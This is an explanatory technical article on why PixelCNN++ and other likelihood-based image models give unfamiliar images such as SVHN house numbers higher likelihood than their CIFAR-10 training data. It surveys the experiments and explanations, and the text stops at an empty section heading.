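# Why PixelCNN++ and other autoregressive image models can give high likelihood to unfamiliar images

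## How PixelCNN++ assigns a probability to an image

PixelCNN++ is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible digital image of a fixed size. Salimans, Karpathy and colleagues (2017), in *PixelCNN++*, presented it as a simpler and better-performing version of PixelCNN, which researchers at Google DeepMind had introduced the year before. Both are autoregressive models: they predict an image one pixel at a time, each pixel from the ones before it. Drawing a value from each prediction in turn produces a new image. To score an existing image, one instead checks how much probability each prediction gave to the value that is actually there, and multiplies the results. The product is the image's *likelihood* under the model, and papers usually report its logarithm. (Statisticians reserve the word for a function of the model's parameters; the literature on image models is looser.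 For models of continuous values the likelihood is a probability density.)

In 2018 researchers found that image models that compute an exact likelihood often give unfamiliar images a higher likelihood than familiar ones, even though likelihood seems like a natural test of whether an image resembles the training data. The competing explanations depend on how a model computes the likelihood, so this section describes that first.

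### Flagging images by low likelihood

A classifier whose only labels are "dog" and "truck" has to return one of them even for an X-ray, and may do so with high confidence. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of catching such inputs before anyone relies on the answer. An image is in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the training images, and OOD otherwise.

Researchers usually trace the use of probability to detect unfamiliar input to Christopher Bishop's *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994). Bishop was concerned that a network in routine use will sooner or later receive input that differs from its training data, and he tested a measure of novelty on a network that monitored oil flow in pipelines. In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2020) describe a rule that accepts every point whose density exceeds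 a threshold λ and flags the rest. This is a one-sided likelihood test, since it flags only low densities. One can set λ so that the accepted points hold, for example, 95% of the total probability. Nobody knows the true density of natural photographs, so researchers use a trained model's density instead. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) describe the intended use, which is to withhold a classifier's prediction when the density is too low, because the training data probably included few examples in that region.

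Researchers often compare detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, because it doesn't require choosing a threshold. The curve plots the share of OOD images correctly flagged against the share of in-distribution images wrongly flagged as the threshold varies. The area under it equals the chance that the detector ranks a random OOD image as more suspicious than a random in-distribution one. Guessing yields 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the detector tends to rank in-distribution images as more suspicious.

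The rule is appealing partly because it needs no examples of OOD images, but it does make an assumption about them. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proves that ranking by in-distribution density gives the best possible AUROC if OOD images are spread uniformly over the space. The ideal detector compares an image's probability under the OOD source with its probability under the training source, and when the first is the same for every image, only the second affects the ranking. But images with uniformly random colour values look like television static, not like house numbers or faces.

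### One factor per pixel

For any two quantities, the definition of conditional probability gives p(a, b) = p(a) · p(b | a). Treat the pair as a single quantity, add a third, and the same step gives p(a, b, c) = p(a) · p(b | a) · p(c | a, b). Repeating this through all N pixels of an image x yields the chain rule in the form that autoregressive models use:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · … · p(x_N | x₁, …, x_{N−1})

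This autoregressive factorisation holds exactly for every distribution and any order of the pixels, and it does not assume that pixels are independent. Any error in the model comes from its estimates of the individual factors. Zang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction-based Image Editing*, give the same formula for current autoregressive image editors, where each factor can cover a patch instead of a single pixel.

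The factorisation also ensures that the probabilities of all possible images sum to one, without the model having to add them up. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 colour values (red, green and blue for each pixel), each with 256 possible levels, so there are 256^3072 possible images. A model that gave each image an arbitrary score would have to add up all the scores to turn them into probabilities, which no computer can do. In PixelCNN++, each factor already sums to one over the values its pixel can take. Summing the product over the last pixel's values therefore removes the last factor, and repeating this for each earlier pixel leaves a total of exactly one.

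Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so an image's log-likelihood is the total of its pixels' log-probabilities. Pixels that matter to what the picture shows get no extra weight.

### From context to prediction

PixelCNN++ orders pixels row by row from the top, and left to right within each row, as in *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* (van den Oord, Kalchbrenner and Kavukcuoglu, 2016). A pixel's context is every pixel in the rows above it, plus those to its left in its own row. One network, with the same weights at every position, predicts each pixel from its context.

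The network is convolutional. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. An ordinary filter would also cover the current pixel and some pixels below it and to its right, and would leak the answer. PixelCNN masks its filters, which means setting the offending weights to zero. (Shifting the image by a row or a column before an ordinary convolution has the same effect.)

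Stacks of masked filters missed up to a quarter of the context they should have covered, on the upper right. Van den Oord, Espeholt and colleagues removed this blind spot in *Conditional Image Generation with PixelCNN Decoders* (2016) by running two stacks in parallel. The vertical stack covers the rows above the pixel. The horizontal stack covers the current row up to the pixel and takes in the vertical stack's output at every layer. The vertical stack receives no input from the horizontal stack, because that would give it access to pixels that the prediction must not use.

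PixelCNN++ keeps the two stacks but changes their internal structure. For a 32 × 32 image, the model has six blocks of five layers each. Downsampling steps after the first and second blocks each halve the height and width, so the middle blocks work on an 8 × 8 grid, where neighbouring cells represent regions several pixels apart in the original. Upsampling later restores the full size. Downsampling brings in distant parts of the context with little computation, but it discards fine detail. Short-cut connections restore this detail by linking the layers of the first block to the matching layers of the sixth, the second to the fifth, and the third to the fourth. When Salimans and colleagues removed the short-cuts, the model failed to train.

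Scoring an existing image is fast. All its pixels are already known, so the network can compute all 1,024 predictions in one pass. Generating an image takes one pass per pixel, because each new pixel must be fed back into the network before it can predict the next.

### The probability of a colour value

The original PixelCNN ended in a softmax layer, which assigned a separate probability to each of the 256 possible values of a pixel's colour channel. A softmax treats these values as unrelated labels, so the network has to learn from data that 128 lies next to 127. PixelCNN++ builds in the ordering by predicting a distribution over a continuous intensity, which it assumes is then rounded to a whole number from 0 to 255.

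The distribution is a mixture of logistics. A logistic is a bell-shaped curve, similar to a Gaussian, with its centre at the location μ and its width set by the scale s. A mixture adds several of these curves with weights π that sum to one, so a prediction can have more than one peak, for example when the next pixel could belong to either a dark object or the bright sky behind it. About five curves are enough for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs.

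The probability of the colour value x is the area under the mixture between x − 0.5 and x + 0.5. For logistics this area has a simple formula, because the area to the left of any point is the sigmoid function σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)):

P(x) = Σₖ πₖ · [σ((x + 0.5 − μₖ) / sₖ) − σ((x − 0.5 − μₖ) / sₖ)]

At x = 0 the lower limit becomes minus infinity, and at x = 255 the upper limit becomes plus infinity, so the 256 areas cover the whole curve and sum to one. The values 0 and 255 therefore include the probability in the tails, which suits CIFAR-10, where 255 is much more frequent than the values just below it.

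For each pixel, the network predicts red first, then green with a location that shifts linearly with the red value, then blue with a location that depends on both red and green. All three colours share the same choice of mixture component. With five components, the network outputs 50 numbers per pixel. The softmax version that Salimans and colleagues built for comparison needed 1,536 and trained more slowly.

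Suppose a single logistic centred at 120 models one colour value, and the true value is also 120. With a narrow scale, s = 2, the probability is σ(0.25) − σ(−0.25) = 0.562 − 0.438 = 0.124. With a wide scale, s = 20, it is σ(0.025) − σ(−0.025), or about 0.0125, a tenth as much. The table adds two cases in which the true value differs from the centre, and also gives each probability in bits (its negative base-2 logarithm).

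| True value | Narrow logistic (s = 2) | Wide logistic (s = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0.124 (3.0 bits) | 0.0125 (6.3 bits) |
| 130 | 0.0034 (8.2 bits) | 0.0118 (6.4 bits) |
| 140 | 0.00002 (15.4 bits) | 0.0098 (6.7 bits) |

Spreading the probability evenly over all 256 values would use 8 bits whatever the true value. The narrow prediction uses far fewer when it is right and more when it misses by ten levels, while the wide prediction uses about the same number in both cases. *Shaken, and Stirred* (Umapathi, Chauhan et al., 2022) splits a pixel's likelihood into two sources, the accuracy of the location and the confidence expressed by the scale, and a high likelihood requires both. When the scale s is 0.5, an exact prediction uses only 1.1 bits, so a region where each pixel follows almost surely from its neighbours adds very little to the image's total bits.

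### Bits per dimension

Adding up the bits for all colour values and dividing by their number gives the usual unit:

bits per dimension = −log₂ p(x) / D

where D is the number of colour values. Lower means more probable. Some papers write "bits per sub-pixel", or even "bits per pixel", for the same quantity.

PixelCNN++ averages 2.92 bits per dimension on the CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 3.14 for the original PixelCNN. Each image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so an image with the average score takes about 8,970 bits, which corresponds to a probability of 2^(−8970), or roughly 10^(−2700). This is tiny, but far higher than the 2^(−24576) that uniform guessing would assign to any image.

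Theis, van den Oord and Bethge explain in *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015) that the average negative log-likelihood, measured in bits, is the average number of bits needed to store the images without loss, using a code built from the model. On CIFAR-10, PNG needs 5.87 bits per dimension, according to *Tips for Training Likelihood Models* (2019), while the best model of mid-2019, the Sparse Transformer, reached 2.80.

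A small difference in bits per dimension means a large difference in probability. A gap of 0.01 adds up to 31 bits over the whole image, which makes one image more than a billion times as probable as the other.

### What training optimises

Maximum likelihood training adjusts the network's weights to raise the average log-likelihood of the training images. It rests on the i.i.d. assumption about images: each training image is an independent draw from one and the same distribution. The log-likelihood of the whole training set is then the sum over its images. (Pixels within an image are another matter. They depend heavily on one another, and the network lives off that dependence.)

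Write p* for the distribution of the source and p for the model's. The average cost of an image from the source splits in two:

average of −log₂ p(x) = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p)

The first part is the entropy of the source, the average of −log₂ p*(x). It is high for varied, textured images and low for simple ones, and no model can get below it. Images whose log-probability lies close to this average make up the typical set. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log₂ [p*(x) / p(x)], which is the average number of extra bits needed when using p instead of p*. It is zero only when the two distributions agree. Training cannot change the entropy, so raising the average log-likelihood means reducing the KL divergence.

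Nobody knows the entropy of the source behind CIFAR-10, so PixelCNN++'s score of 2.92 bits per dimension can't be used to tell how close the model comes to the true distribution. A later model scored 2.80. If the test images are a fair sample, at least 0.12 bits per dimension of the PixelCNN++ score, or about 370 bits per image, was therefore due to the model's divergence from the true distribution.

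The averages in these formulas are taken over images from the source, so they include only images in its *support*, the set of images to which a distribution gives more than zero probability. Training changes the model's output for images outside that set only indirectly, through the shared weights and the requirement that probabilities sum to one. The model's own support includes every possible image, because the tails of a logistic distribution never reach zero.

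A training set is also only a sample of the source. A model that memorised the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and gave each a probability of 1/50,000 would need only 15.6 bits to encode each one, but it would give every new photograph a probability of zero. Salimans and colleagues produced a milder case by leaving out dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Negative log-likelihood fell below 2.0 bits per dimension on the training images but ended above 6.0 on the test images. Researchers therefore compare models on images held back from training.

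### Other models and the datasets

Much of the evidence on OOD detection comes from two other kinds of model. A normalising flow such as Glow passes the whole image through an invertible network to a vector with a simple distribution. It computes the image's exact density from the vector's density and how much the network stretches or squeezes the space around the image. A variational autoencoder compresses the image into a short code and decodes it. Its likelihood sums over all possible codes, so in practice it is estimated or bounded from below. Densities can't be compared directly with the probabilities of PixelCNN++. Theis and colleagues give the standard remedy, which is to add uniform noise to the whole-number colour values. The average log-density is then a lower bound on the average log-probability of a matching discrete model.

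Five datasets recur in the experiments:

- CIFAR-10 has 32 × 32 colour photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes.
- SVHN has colour photographs of house numbers, also 32 × 32.
- CelebA has photographs of celebrities' faces, which experimenters scale down to the size they need.
- MNIST has handwritten digits in greyscale, 28 × 28.
- FashionMNIST has greyscale pictures of clothes, shoes and bags in the same format as MNIST.

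Because the formats match, a model trained on CIFAR-10 can score a house number from SVHN without any change, and one trained on FashionMNIST can score a handwritten digit.

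## What happened when likelihood was used to detect unfamiliar images

Bishop's idea was more than twenty years old, and still had supporters, when image models became good enough to try it on colour photographs. It came up in December 2017 in a panel discussion at a workshop on approximate Bayesian inference, where Tim Salimans, the first author of the PixelCNN++ paper, was a panellist. Between September and December 2018, four research groups published tests of it on modern image models, and all four found datasets on which likelihood did worse than guessing.

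### House numbers under a model of animals and vehicles

Nalisnick and colleagues ran the most detailed of these tests. They trained a model on one dataset, then scored held-out test images from that dataset and images from a different dataset in the same format. If likelihood measures familiarity, the model should give the other dataset lower likelihood. Most of their experiments used a version of Glow, a normalising flow, small enough to run on a single graphics processor. It performed only slightly worse than the full-sized Glow, averaging 3.46 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 against 3.35.

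These are the averages for two of their Glow models, in bits per dimension:

| Glow trained on CIFAR-10 | Bits | Glow trained on FashionMNIST | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, training images | 3.386 | FashionMNIST, training images | 2.902 |
| CIFAR-10, test images | 3.464 | FashionMNIST, test images | 2.958 |
| SVHN, test images | 2.389 | MNIST, test images | 1.833 |
| Every value 128 (plain grey) | 0.589 | Every value 0 | 0.339 |
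| Random values | 15.773 | Random values | 8.686 |

The model trained on animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) needs about 1.1 fewer bits per colour value for a house number (SVHN) than for a new CIFAR-10 photograph, or about 3,300 fewer bits over an image's 3,072 values. Handwritten digits have a similar advantage over clothes. Overfitting can't explain this, since CIFAR-10 training and test images differ by less than 0.08 bits per value. Because a few extreme images can skew an average, Nalisnick and colleagues also plotted histograms of the individual scores. The SVHN histogram as a whole lay at higher likelihoods than the CIFAR-10 one.

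Other training sets gave similar results. A Glow model trained on CelebA also gave SVHN's house numbers a higher likelihood than faces. One trained on ImageNet, a much larger and more varied collection of photographs, gave SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a related dataset with a hundred classes) a higher likelihood than ImageNet itself. The difference was large for SVHN and modest for the two CIFAR sets.

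The effect disappears when the datasets are swapped. A Glow trained on SVHN gives CIFAR-10 photographs a lower likelihood than house numbers, and a Glow trained on MNIST gives FashionMNIST images a lower likelihood than MNIST digits. The Glow trained on SVHN averages 2.057 bits per dimension on new house numbers, while one trained on CIFAR-10 averages 2.389 on the same images. The CIFAR-10 model needs about a third of a bit more per dimension because it never saw house numbers in training. But house numbers take so many fewer bits to encode than photographs that the CIFAR-10 model still gives them a much higher likelihood.

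Nalisnick and colleagues then tested a variational autoencoder and a gated PixelCNN, the 2016 autoregressive design with two stacks of filters that preceded PixelCNN++. For both models they published histograms instead of averages. In the PixelCNN's histograms, SVHN images generally have higher likelihoods than the CIFAR-10 training and test images, and MNIST images generally have higher likelihoods than FashionMNIST images. This PixelCNN ends in a softmax over the 256 colour values, so the effect does not require the logistic curves of PixelCNN++.

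### Checks on the result

Stopping training early would not have avoided the effect in Nalisnick and colleagues' experiment with Glow. They tracked the scores of CIFAR-10 and SVHN while the model trained on CIFAR-10, and SVHN had the lower bits per dimension throughout.

An unlucky training run is an unlikely cause of the high likelihoods for house numbers. When five Glow models were trained from different starting weights and their likelihoods for each image were averaged, the histogram looked almost the same as for a single model. A better average might still help, because five models only roughly approximate an average over all plausible settings of the weights, which nobody can compute for a network of this size.

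A flow's likelihood depends partly on how much the network stretches the space around an image, so this stretching might explain why house numbers get higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 photographs. Nalisnick and colleagues plotted the stretching term separately from the density of the vector that the network maps each image to. The vectors of house numbers had slightly lower density than those of the photographs, so the stretching term produced the whole advantage. They then built a restricted Glow in which the stretching term is the same for every image. House numbers still had higher likelihood, even though the stretching term could no longer contribute to the difference.

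The plain grey image in the table is more extreme than any house number, at 0.589 bits per dimension. Nalisnick and colleagues credit two earlier papers with observing that constant inputs often get the highest likelihood. One is on speech synthesis. The other is *Amortised MAP Inference for Image Super-resolution* (2016), in which Sønderby, Caballero and colleagues sharpened low-resolution pictures by looking for a detailed version with high probability under an image model. The new finding in 2018 was that ordinary photographs, not constructed to fool a model, could also get unexpectedly high likelihood.

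Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, independently found the same effect at about the same time. Their Glow, trained on CIFAR-10, had an AUROC of 0.075 on SVHN, so a randomly chosen house number got a higher likelihood than a randomly chosen CIFAR-10 photograph more than nine times out of ten. The same model's AUROC was 0.756 on CelebA and 0.938 on ImageNet photographs reduced to 32 × 32 pixels. On CIFAR-10 images turned upside down it was 0.506, so the likelihood carried practically no information about whether an image was upright. Their experiments also showed the asymmetry. A variational autoencoder trained on MNIST separated FashionMNIST from MNIST perfectly, while one trained on FashionMNIST had an AUROC of 0.423 on MNIST.

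### PixelCNN++

Neither of these groups tested PixelCNN++, but two others did. The earliest of the four reports is *Does Your Model Know the Digit 6 Is Not a Cat?* by Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018). They objected to the usual practice of tuning and testing a detector on the same kind of unfamiliar image. They trained the model on one dataset, chose the threshold using unfamiliar images from a second, and tested the detector on unfamiliar images of another kind from a third. They ran every detector on 308 such combinations, drawn from MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10, other photograph and letter collections, and random noise, but not SVHN.

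Half the images in each test were in-distribution, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The paper called the average accuracy of a likelihood threshold on PixelCNN++ "surprisingly low", and in some settings it fell below 50%. That can only happen if the rule flags a larger share of familiar images than of unfamiliar ones. Poor training is not a good explanation, since the PixelCNN++ model reached 2.98 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, close to the published 2.92. A much simpler method, which judges images by the reconstruction error of an autoencoder (a model that compresses an image and then reconstructs it), did better on every training set.

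Shafaei and colleagues suspected that the autoregressive design was the cause, "specifically when coupled with the IID assumption" (about images, in their usage). They reasoned that the network learns to estimate the likelihood only near the training data. They added that the quality of PixelCNN++'s generated samples fits this account, since sampling steers towards the regions where the model has learned an estimate. The later conference version, *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, repeats the suspicion but omits the remark about samples. Neither version contains an experiment that isolates the autoregressive design as the cause, and the Glow results count against any explanation that applies only to autoregressive models.

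In December 2018, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich tested PixelCNN++ directly on house numbers (SVHN) in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*. With a model trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.158. A threshold that caught 95% of the house numbers would also have flagged 98.8% of the CIFAR-10 photographs. They used this result mainly as a baseline for their own method, which trains the model further on a large collection of other images.

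Dalal, Li and Taori (2019), in *Autoregressive Models*, published the average scores behind such a result for a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10. They credit Nalisnick and colleagues with the discovery in PixelCNN++, but that group used the older gated model. The last column multiplies each score by 3,072.

| Images | Bits per dimension | Bits per image, about |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, test images | 2.92 | 8,970 |
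| SVHN, test images | 2.1 | 6,450 |
| All white | 0.16 | 490 |
| All black | 0.008 | 25 |

The average scores for CIFAR-10 and SVHN differ by 0.82 bits per dimension, or about 2,500 bits per image. The model therefore assigns an SVHN house-number image with the average score roughly 10^750 times the probability of a CIFAR-10 photograph with the average score.

The result for the black image is even stranger. Twenty-five bits correspond to a probability of about one in 30 million, so if the model is taken literally, sampling from it would produce a completely black square about once every 30 million draws. Part of this probably comes from the tails that PixelCNN++ adds to the values 0 and 255, since a prediction centred beyond the end of the scale can put almost all its probability on a single value. But Glow has no such tails, and constant images also scored best under it.

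Dalal and colleagues turned these scores into a detector. They computed the mean and standard deviation of the bits per dimension over the training images, and flagged any image whose bits per dimension exceeded the mean by more than two standard deviations. This one-sided test accepted 94.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images, about as many as such a threshold should accept. It also accepted the black image, the white image and every SVHN image, but rejected all images of random noise.

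### Which pairs of datasets fail

Hendrycks and colleagues tested their PixelCNN++ on eight sources of unfamiliar images. The AUROC ranged from 0.158 for the house numbers in SVHN, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, to 1.00 for Gaussian noise. It was about 0.75 for photographs of scenes and 0.69 for pictures of textures. For CIFAR-100, whose photographs are similar in style to those in CIFAR-10 but show different classes, it was 0.524, barely above the level of guessing.

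One of the eight was a second kind of noise, in which each colour value is randomly set to either the lowest or the highest possible. To a person it looks no more like a photograph than Gaussian noise does, yet the AUROC was only 0.442. Each value carries only one bit, so a model that puts enough probability on the two extremes can encode this noise in as few bits as a photograph, even though it can't predict which extreme each value will take.

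*Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) varied the training set as well. It used PixelCNN++ for CIFAR-10 and CelebA. For TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, it used PixelSNAIL, a later autoregressive model that adds attention, which lets it draw directly on distant pixels. All images were 32 × 32 pixels. The table gives the AUROC of the plain one-sided likelihood test. The last column is for a multivariate Gaussian, a classical statistical model that describes images using only the average of each colour value and how pairs of values vary together.

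| Training images | OOD images | Autoregressive model | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| TinyImageNet | SVHN | 0.05 | 0.00 |

Wang and colleagues put the 95% confidence interval at no more than ±0.011, so sampling error is not an issue here. The 0.16 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN matches the 0.158 that Hendrycks and colleagues measured earlier.

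Likelihood separates CIFAR-10 from CelebA reasonably well, whichever of the two the model was trained on. It fails to detect SVHN images whatever the training set. It flags CIFAR-10 images as unfamiliar when the model was trained on CelebA, but not when it was trained on TinyImageNet, which agrees with what Nalisnick and colleagues found with Glow and ImageNet. Whether PixelCNN++ can detect unfamiliar images by likelihood therefore depends on which images it was trained on and which it has to detect. Reversing the test to flag the most probable images would not fix it. The AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN would rise to 0.84, but the AUROC against CelebA would fall to 0.12, and random noise would pass as familiar.

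The Gaussian scores below 0.5 on the same four pairs as the autoregressive models, even though it has no neural network and is a very poor model of photographs. A model therefore does not need deep learning to give house numbers high likelihood.

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues tested a smaller PixelCNN++, trained on CIFAR-10 to 3.15 bits per dimension, on a wider range of images. The AUROC was 0.00, the lowest possible score, for MNIST, FashionMNIST and Omniglot (a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets), which means the model gave these images higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images. Images of a single constant colour scored 0.09, traffic signs 0.55, ImageNet photographs 0.86 and random noise 1.00. As a control, they compared new CIFAR-10 images with the training images and got 0.51, so the test did not flag images merely because they were missing from the training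 set.

### The competing explanations

Researchers have proposed four main explanations, which are not all mutually exclusive.

- **Local prediction.** A pixel's near neighbours say most of what there is to know about its value, so an image with easily predicted pixels scores high whatever it depicts; Umapathi and colleagues found that a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10 predicts the pixels of SVHN with lower error than those of CIFAR-10.
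- **Simplicity.** Smooth, low-contrast images score high under any reasonable image model, autoregressive or not, and Nalisnick and colleagues' own analysis, which traces SVHN's advantage to the smaller variance of its colour values, belongs here.
- **Typicality.** In high dimensions the most probable outcomes can be ones that almost never occur, so a very high likelihood may itself be a sign that an image is unfamiliar, as Choi and colleagues and Wang and colleagues suggest.
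- **Misestimation.** The true distribution of the training data would give house numbers very little probability, and the model gets this wrong because it saw no training images there, which is close to what Shafaei and colleagues suspected.

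## The view that pixel-by-pixel prediction rewards local detail

The log-likelihood that PixelCNN++ gives a small colour photograph is a sum of 3,072 equally weighted terms, one for each colour value. The argument against pixel-by-pixel prediction is that neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so a network can do well on most of the terms by extending a patch of sky or continuing an edge, whatever the picture shows. A network that learns to do this on animals and vehicles will also do it well on house numbers, which have large even surfaces and few edges. Whether a picture shows a frog or a truck depends on how its distant parts fit together, which affects the sum only slightly. On this view, Shafaei and colleagues were right to suspect the autoregressive design, because most of the predictions it requires are local.

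### What a class label is worth

Suppose someone gives a perfect model of CIFAR-10 the class c of an image before the model scores it. By Bayes' rule, the label multiplies the image's probability by

p(x | c) / p(x) = p(c | x) / p(c)

The ten classes are equally common, so p(c) is 1/10, and p(c | x) cannot exceed 1. Knowing the label therefore raises the image's probability by a factor of ten at most, which saves at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. An average CIFAR-10 photograph takes about 8,970 bits under PixelCNN++, so the label reduces the total by less than 0.04%. Over 3,072 values, that is about 0.001 bits per dimension, too little to show in scores with two decimals.

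Experiments with class labels also support this view. When van den Oord and colleagues gave their gated PixelCNN the class of each ImageNet picture, the likelihood hardly changed, but the generated pictures looked much better. With 1,000 classes, the label carries only about 10 bits, or 0.003 bits per dimension. When Salimans and colleagues added labels to PixelCNN++, the score on CIFAR-10 test images got slightly worse (2.94 bits per dimension instead of 2.92) because the network with labels was harder to keep from overfitting.

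The 3.3-bit bound does not by itself show that content has little effect on likelihood, however. Supplying the class label saves so few bits partly because the pixels soon reveal the class anyway. If half the greyscale images in a collection were entirely black and half entirely white, the label "black" would save one bit. Yet a network with no access to earlier pixels would need one bit for every pixel, or 1,024 bits for a 32 × 32 image. The bound also leaves out other content, such as the object's shape, pose and position, and does not limit how low a probability a model could assign to an image outside the ten classes. To find out how small the effect of content is, one has to measure what distant pixels contribute.

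### Models with a small window

Salimans and colleagues did a version of this measurement in the PixelCNN++ paper. They removed the downsampling and cut the number of layers, so that each prediction could use only 60 nearby pixels, in a rectangle 11 wide and 5 high above the pixel plus 5 pixels to its left. The best such network averaged 3.07 bits per dimension. Uniform guessing scores 8 bits, so the small-window network lowered the score by 4.93 bits. The full network, with its wider context, lowered it by only another 0.15, or about 460 bits per image, and some of that may come from its greater capacity. A slightly larger window brought the score to 3.03, but the images that model generated still lacked global structure.

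Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh (2021), in *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling*, applied the same idea to OOD images. Their local autoregressive model predicts each pixel from the 24 earlier pixels within three rows and three columns of it. A masked 7 × 7 filter in the first layer sets this window, and all later filters are 1 × 1, so they cannot bring in more pixels. They compared it with a full model, an ordinary PixelCNN with the same logistic mixtures as PixelCNN++. The table gives average bits per dimension.

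| Training images | Test images | Full model | Local model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.12 | 3.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 3.33 | 3.35 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST | 2.78 | 2.89 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 1.50 | 1.49 |

The local model cannot represent a frog or a digit, yet it gives house numbers an advantage of 1.12 bits per dimension over CIFAR-10 photographs. Under the full model, the advantage is 0.99. The whole effect is therefore already present in predictions from a few neighbouring pixels. Distant context reduces it slightly because it improves predictions for CIFAR-10 photographs but, on average, neither improves nor worsens them for house numbers.

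Widening the FashionMNIST model's window from a reach of one pixel to two improved its scores on both clothes and digits. Widening it from two pixels to five improved the score on clothes further, from 2.93 to 2.88, but slightly worsened the score on digits, from 1.48 to 1.51. Zhang and colleagues conclude that datasets share local features but differ in non-local ones. As further evidence, they built a file compressor from the local model. After training on CIFAR-10 alone, it stored full-sized ImageNet photographs at 3.24 bits per dimension, compared with 5.12 for PNG.

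If local features are common to all images, dividing them out should leave what is particular to the training set. Zhang and colleagues treat the full model's probability p_f as proportional to a local part p_l times a non-local part, and score an image by the likelihood ratio

log p_f(x) − log p_l(x)

Based on the table, this is about 400 bits for an average CIFAR-10 photograph and about zero for an average house number. Using the ratio instead of the full model's likelihood raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.113 to 0.969, and against CelebA from 0.602 to 0.949. The window must be small because one covering the whole image would make the two models equal and the score zero for every image.

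A theoretical result also links distant context to content. In a collection of zebra and leopard pictures, stripes in one corner of a picture make stripes in the opposite corner more likely, because both depend on the species. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakdown of Local Denoising as Semantic Speciation*, assume that class labels explain at least a fixed fraction of such dependence between distant regions. They prove that any stage of generation at which nearby context is not enough falls within the period when the picture's class becomes settled. The theorem covers autoregressive models as well as diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise, but all the experiments use diffusion models.

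### Stirring and shaking

Umapathi and colleagues looked for the split between local and long-range information inside PixelCNN++. Their network trained on CIFAR-10 had lower error on SVHN than on CIFAR-10, and it was also more confident on SVHN, meaning that its logistic curves were narrower. With FashionMNIST and MNIST, the digits' higher likelihood came from confidence alone. The errors were marginally larger on digits than on clothes, but the curves were much narrower, probably because digits have so much black background.

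Umapathi and colleagues then removed parts of the network. Their version of PixelCNN++ has an extra set of layers at its centre, working on a 4 × 4 grid in which each cell stands for an 8 × 8 region of the image. These layers handle the longest-range dependencies. Removing them left the likelihood of SVHN images practically unchanged but noticeably altered that of CIFAR-10 images. Removing the finer 8 × 8 and 16 × 16 layers reduced the likelihood of SVHN images much more. The team expressed each effect as a share of the loss from removing all three sets, separately for each dataset, so the results show how heavily the model relies on each scale but don't give the number of bits lost.

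Another experiment kept the network unchanged and turned the images upside down. In an inverted face the eyes are below the nose, so the context is wrong for a model trained on upright faces, although most pixels still have the same neighbours. A PixelCNN++ trained on CelebA gave inverted faces systematically lower likelihood than the same faces upright. For traffic signs, which were OOD for this model, upright and inverted images had virtually identical likelihoods.

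This suggests a score. If x′ is a rearranged copy of the image x, then

log p_LR(x) = log p(x) − log p(x′)

is the amount of log-likelihood that the image loses through the rearrangement. Local dependencies contribute about equally to both terms and should cancel. A familiar image should lose a lot, and an unfamiliar one little, so a low score marks an image as OOD.

Inversion alone is not always enough. The digits 0, 1 and 8 look much the same upside down, a 6 becomes a 9, and a PixelCNN++ trained on SVHN gave upright and inverted house numbers similar likelihoods. Umapathi and colleagues therefore add up the scores from several rearrangements. "Stirring" uses seven: rotations by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, the mirror image, and the same three rotations of the mirror image. "Shaking" cuts the image into halves or quarters and moves every piece to a new place, which can be done in nine ways.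 Before computing either score, they classify an image as OOD if its ordinary log-likelihood is more than three median absolute deviations below the training images' median. This filter matters most for random noise, where the score is a small difference between two very large numbers. Without it, stirring's AUROC on noise fell as low as 0.55 for greyscale images.

For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, stirring reached an AUROC of about 0.95. Shaking also greatly improved on the plain likelihood, but it was weaker than stirring on CIFAR-10, perhaps because objects appear in different places in each image and the cuts divide them inconsistently. Among 72 pairs of datasets, stirring's clearest failure was an AUROC of about 0.82 for a model of handwritten letters tested on handwritten digits, though some letters and digits are hard for anyone to tell apart.

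Neither rearrangement isolates long-range dependencies perfectly. A quarter turn also changes local patterns, because it makes horizons vertical and puts the light on the wrong side. Shaking changes local patterns less, since only the pixels along the cuts get new neighbours, and it also improved detection. The inversion result is compatible with the finding by Choi and colleagues that their Glow model's likelihoods could not separate upright from inverted CIFAR-10 images, because their test compared different photographs, which differ in likelihood for many reasons besides orientation. Comparing a photograph with its own rearranged copy removes most of those differences.

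### Background and content

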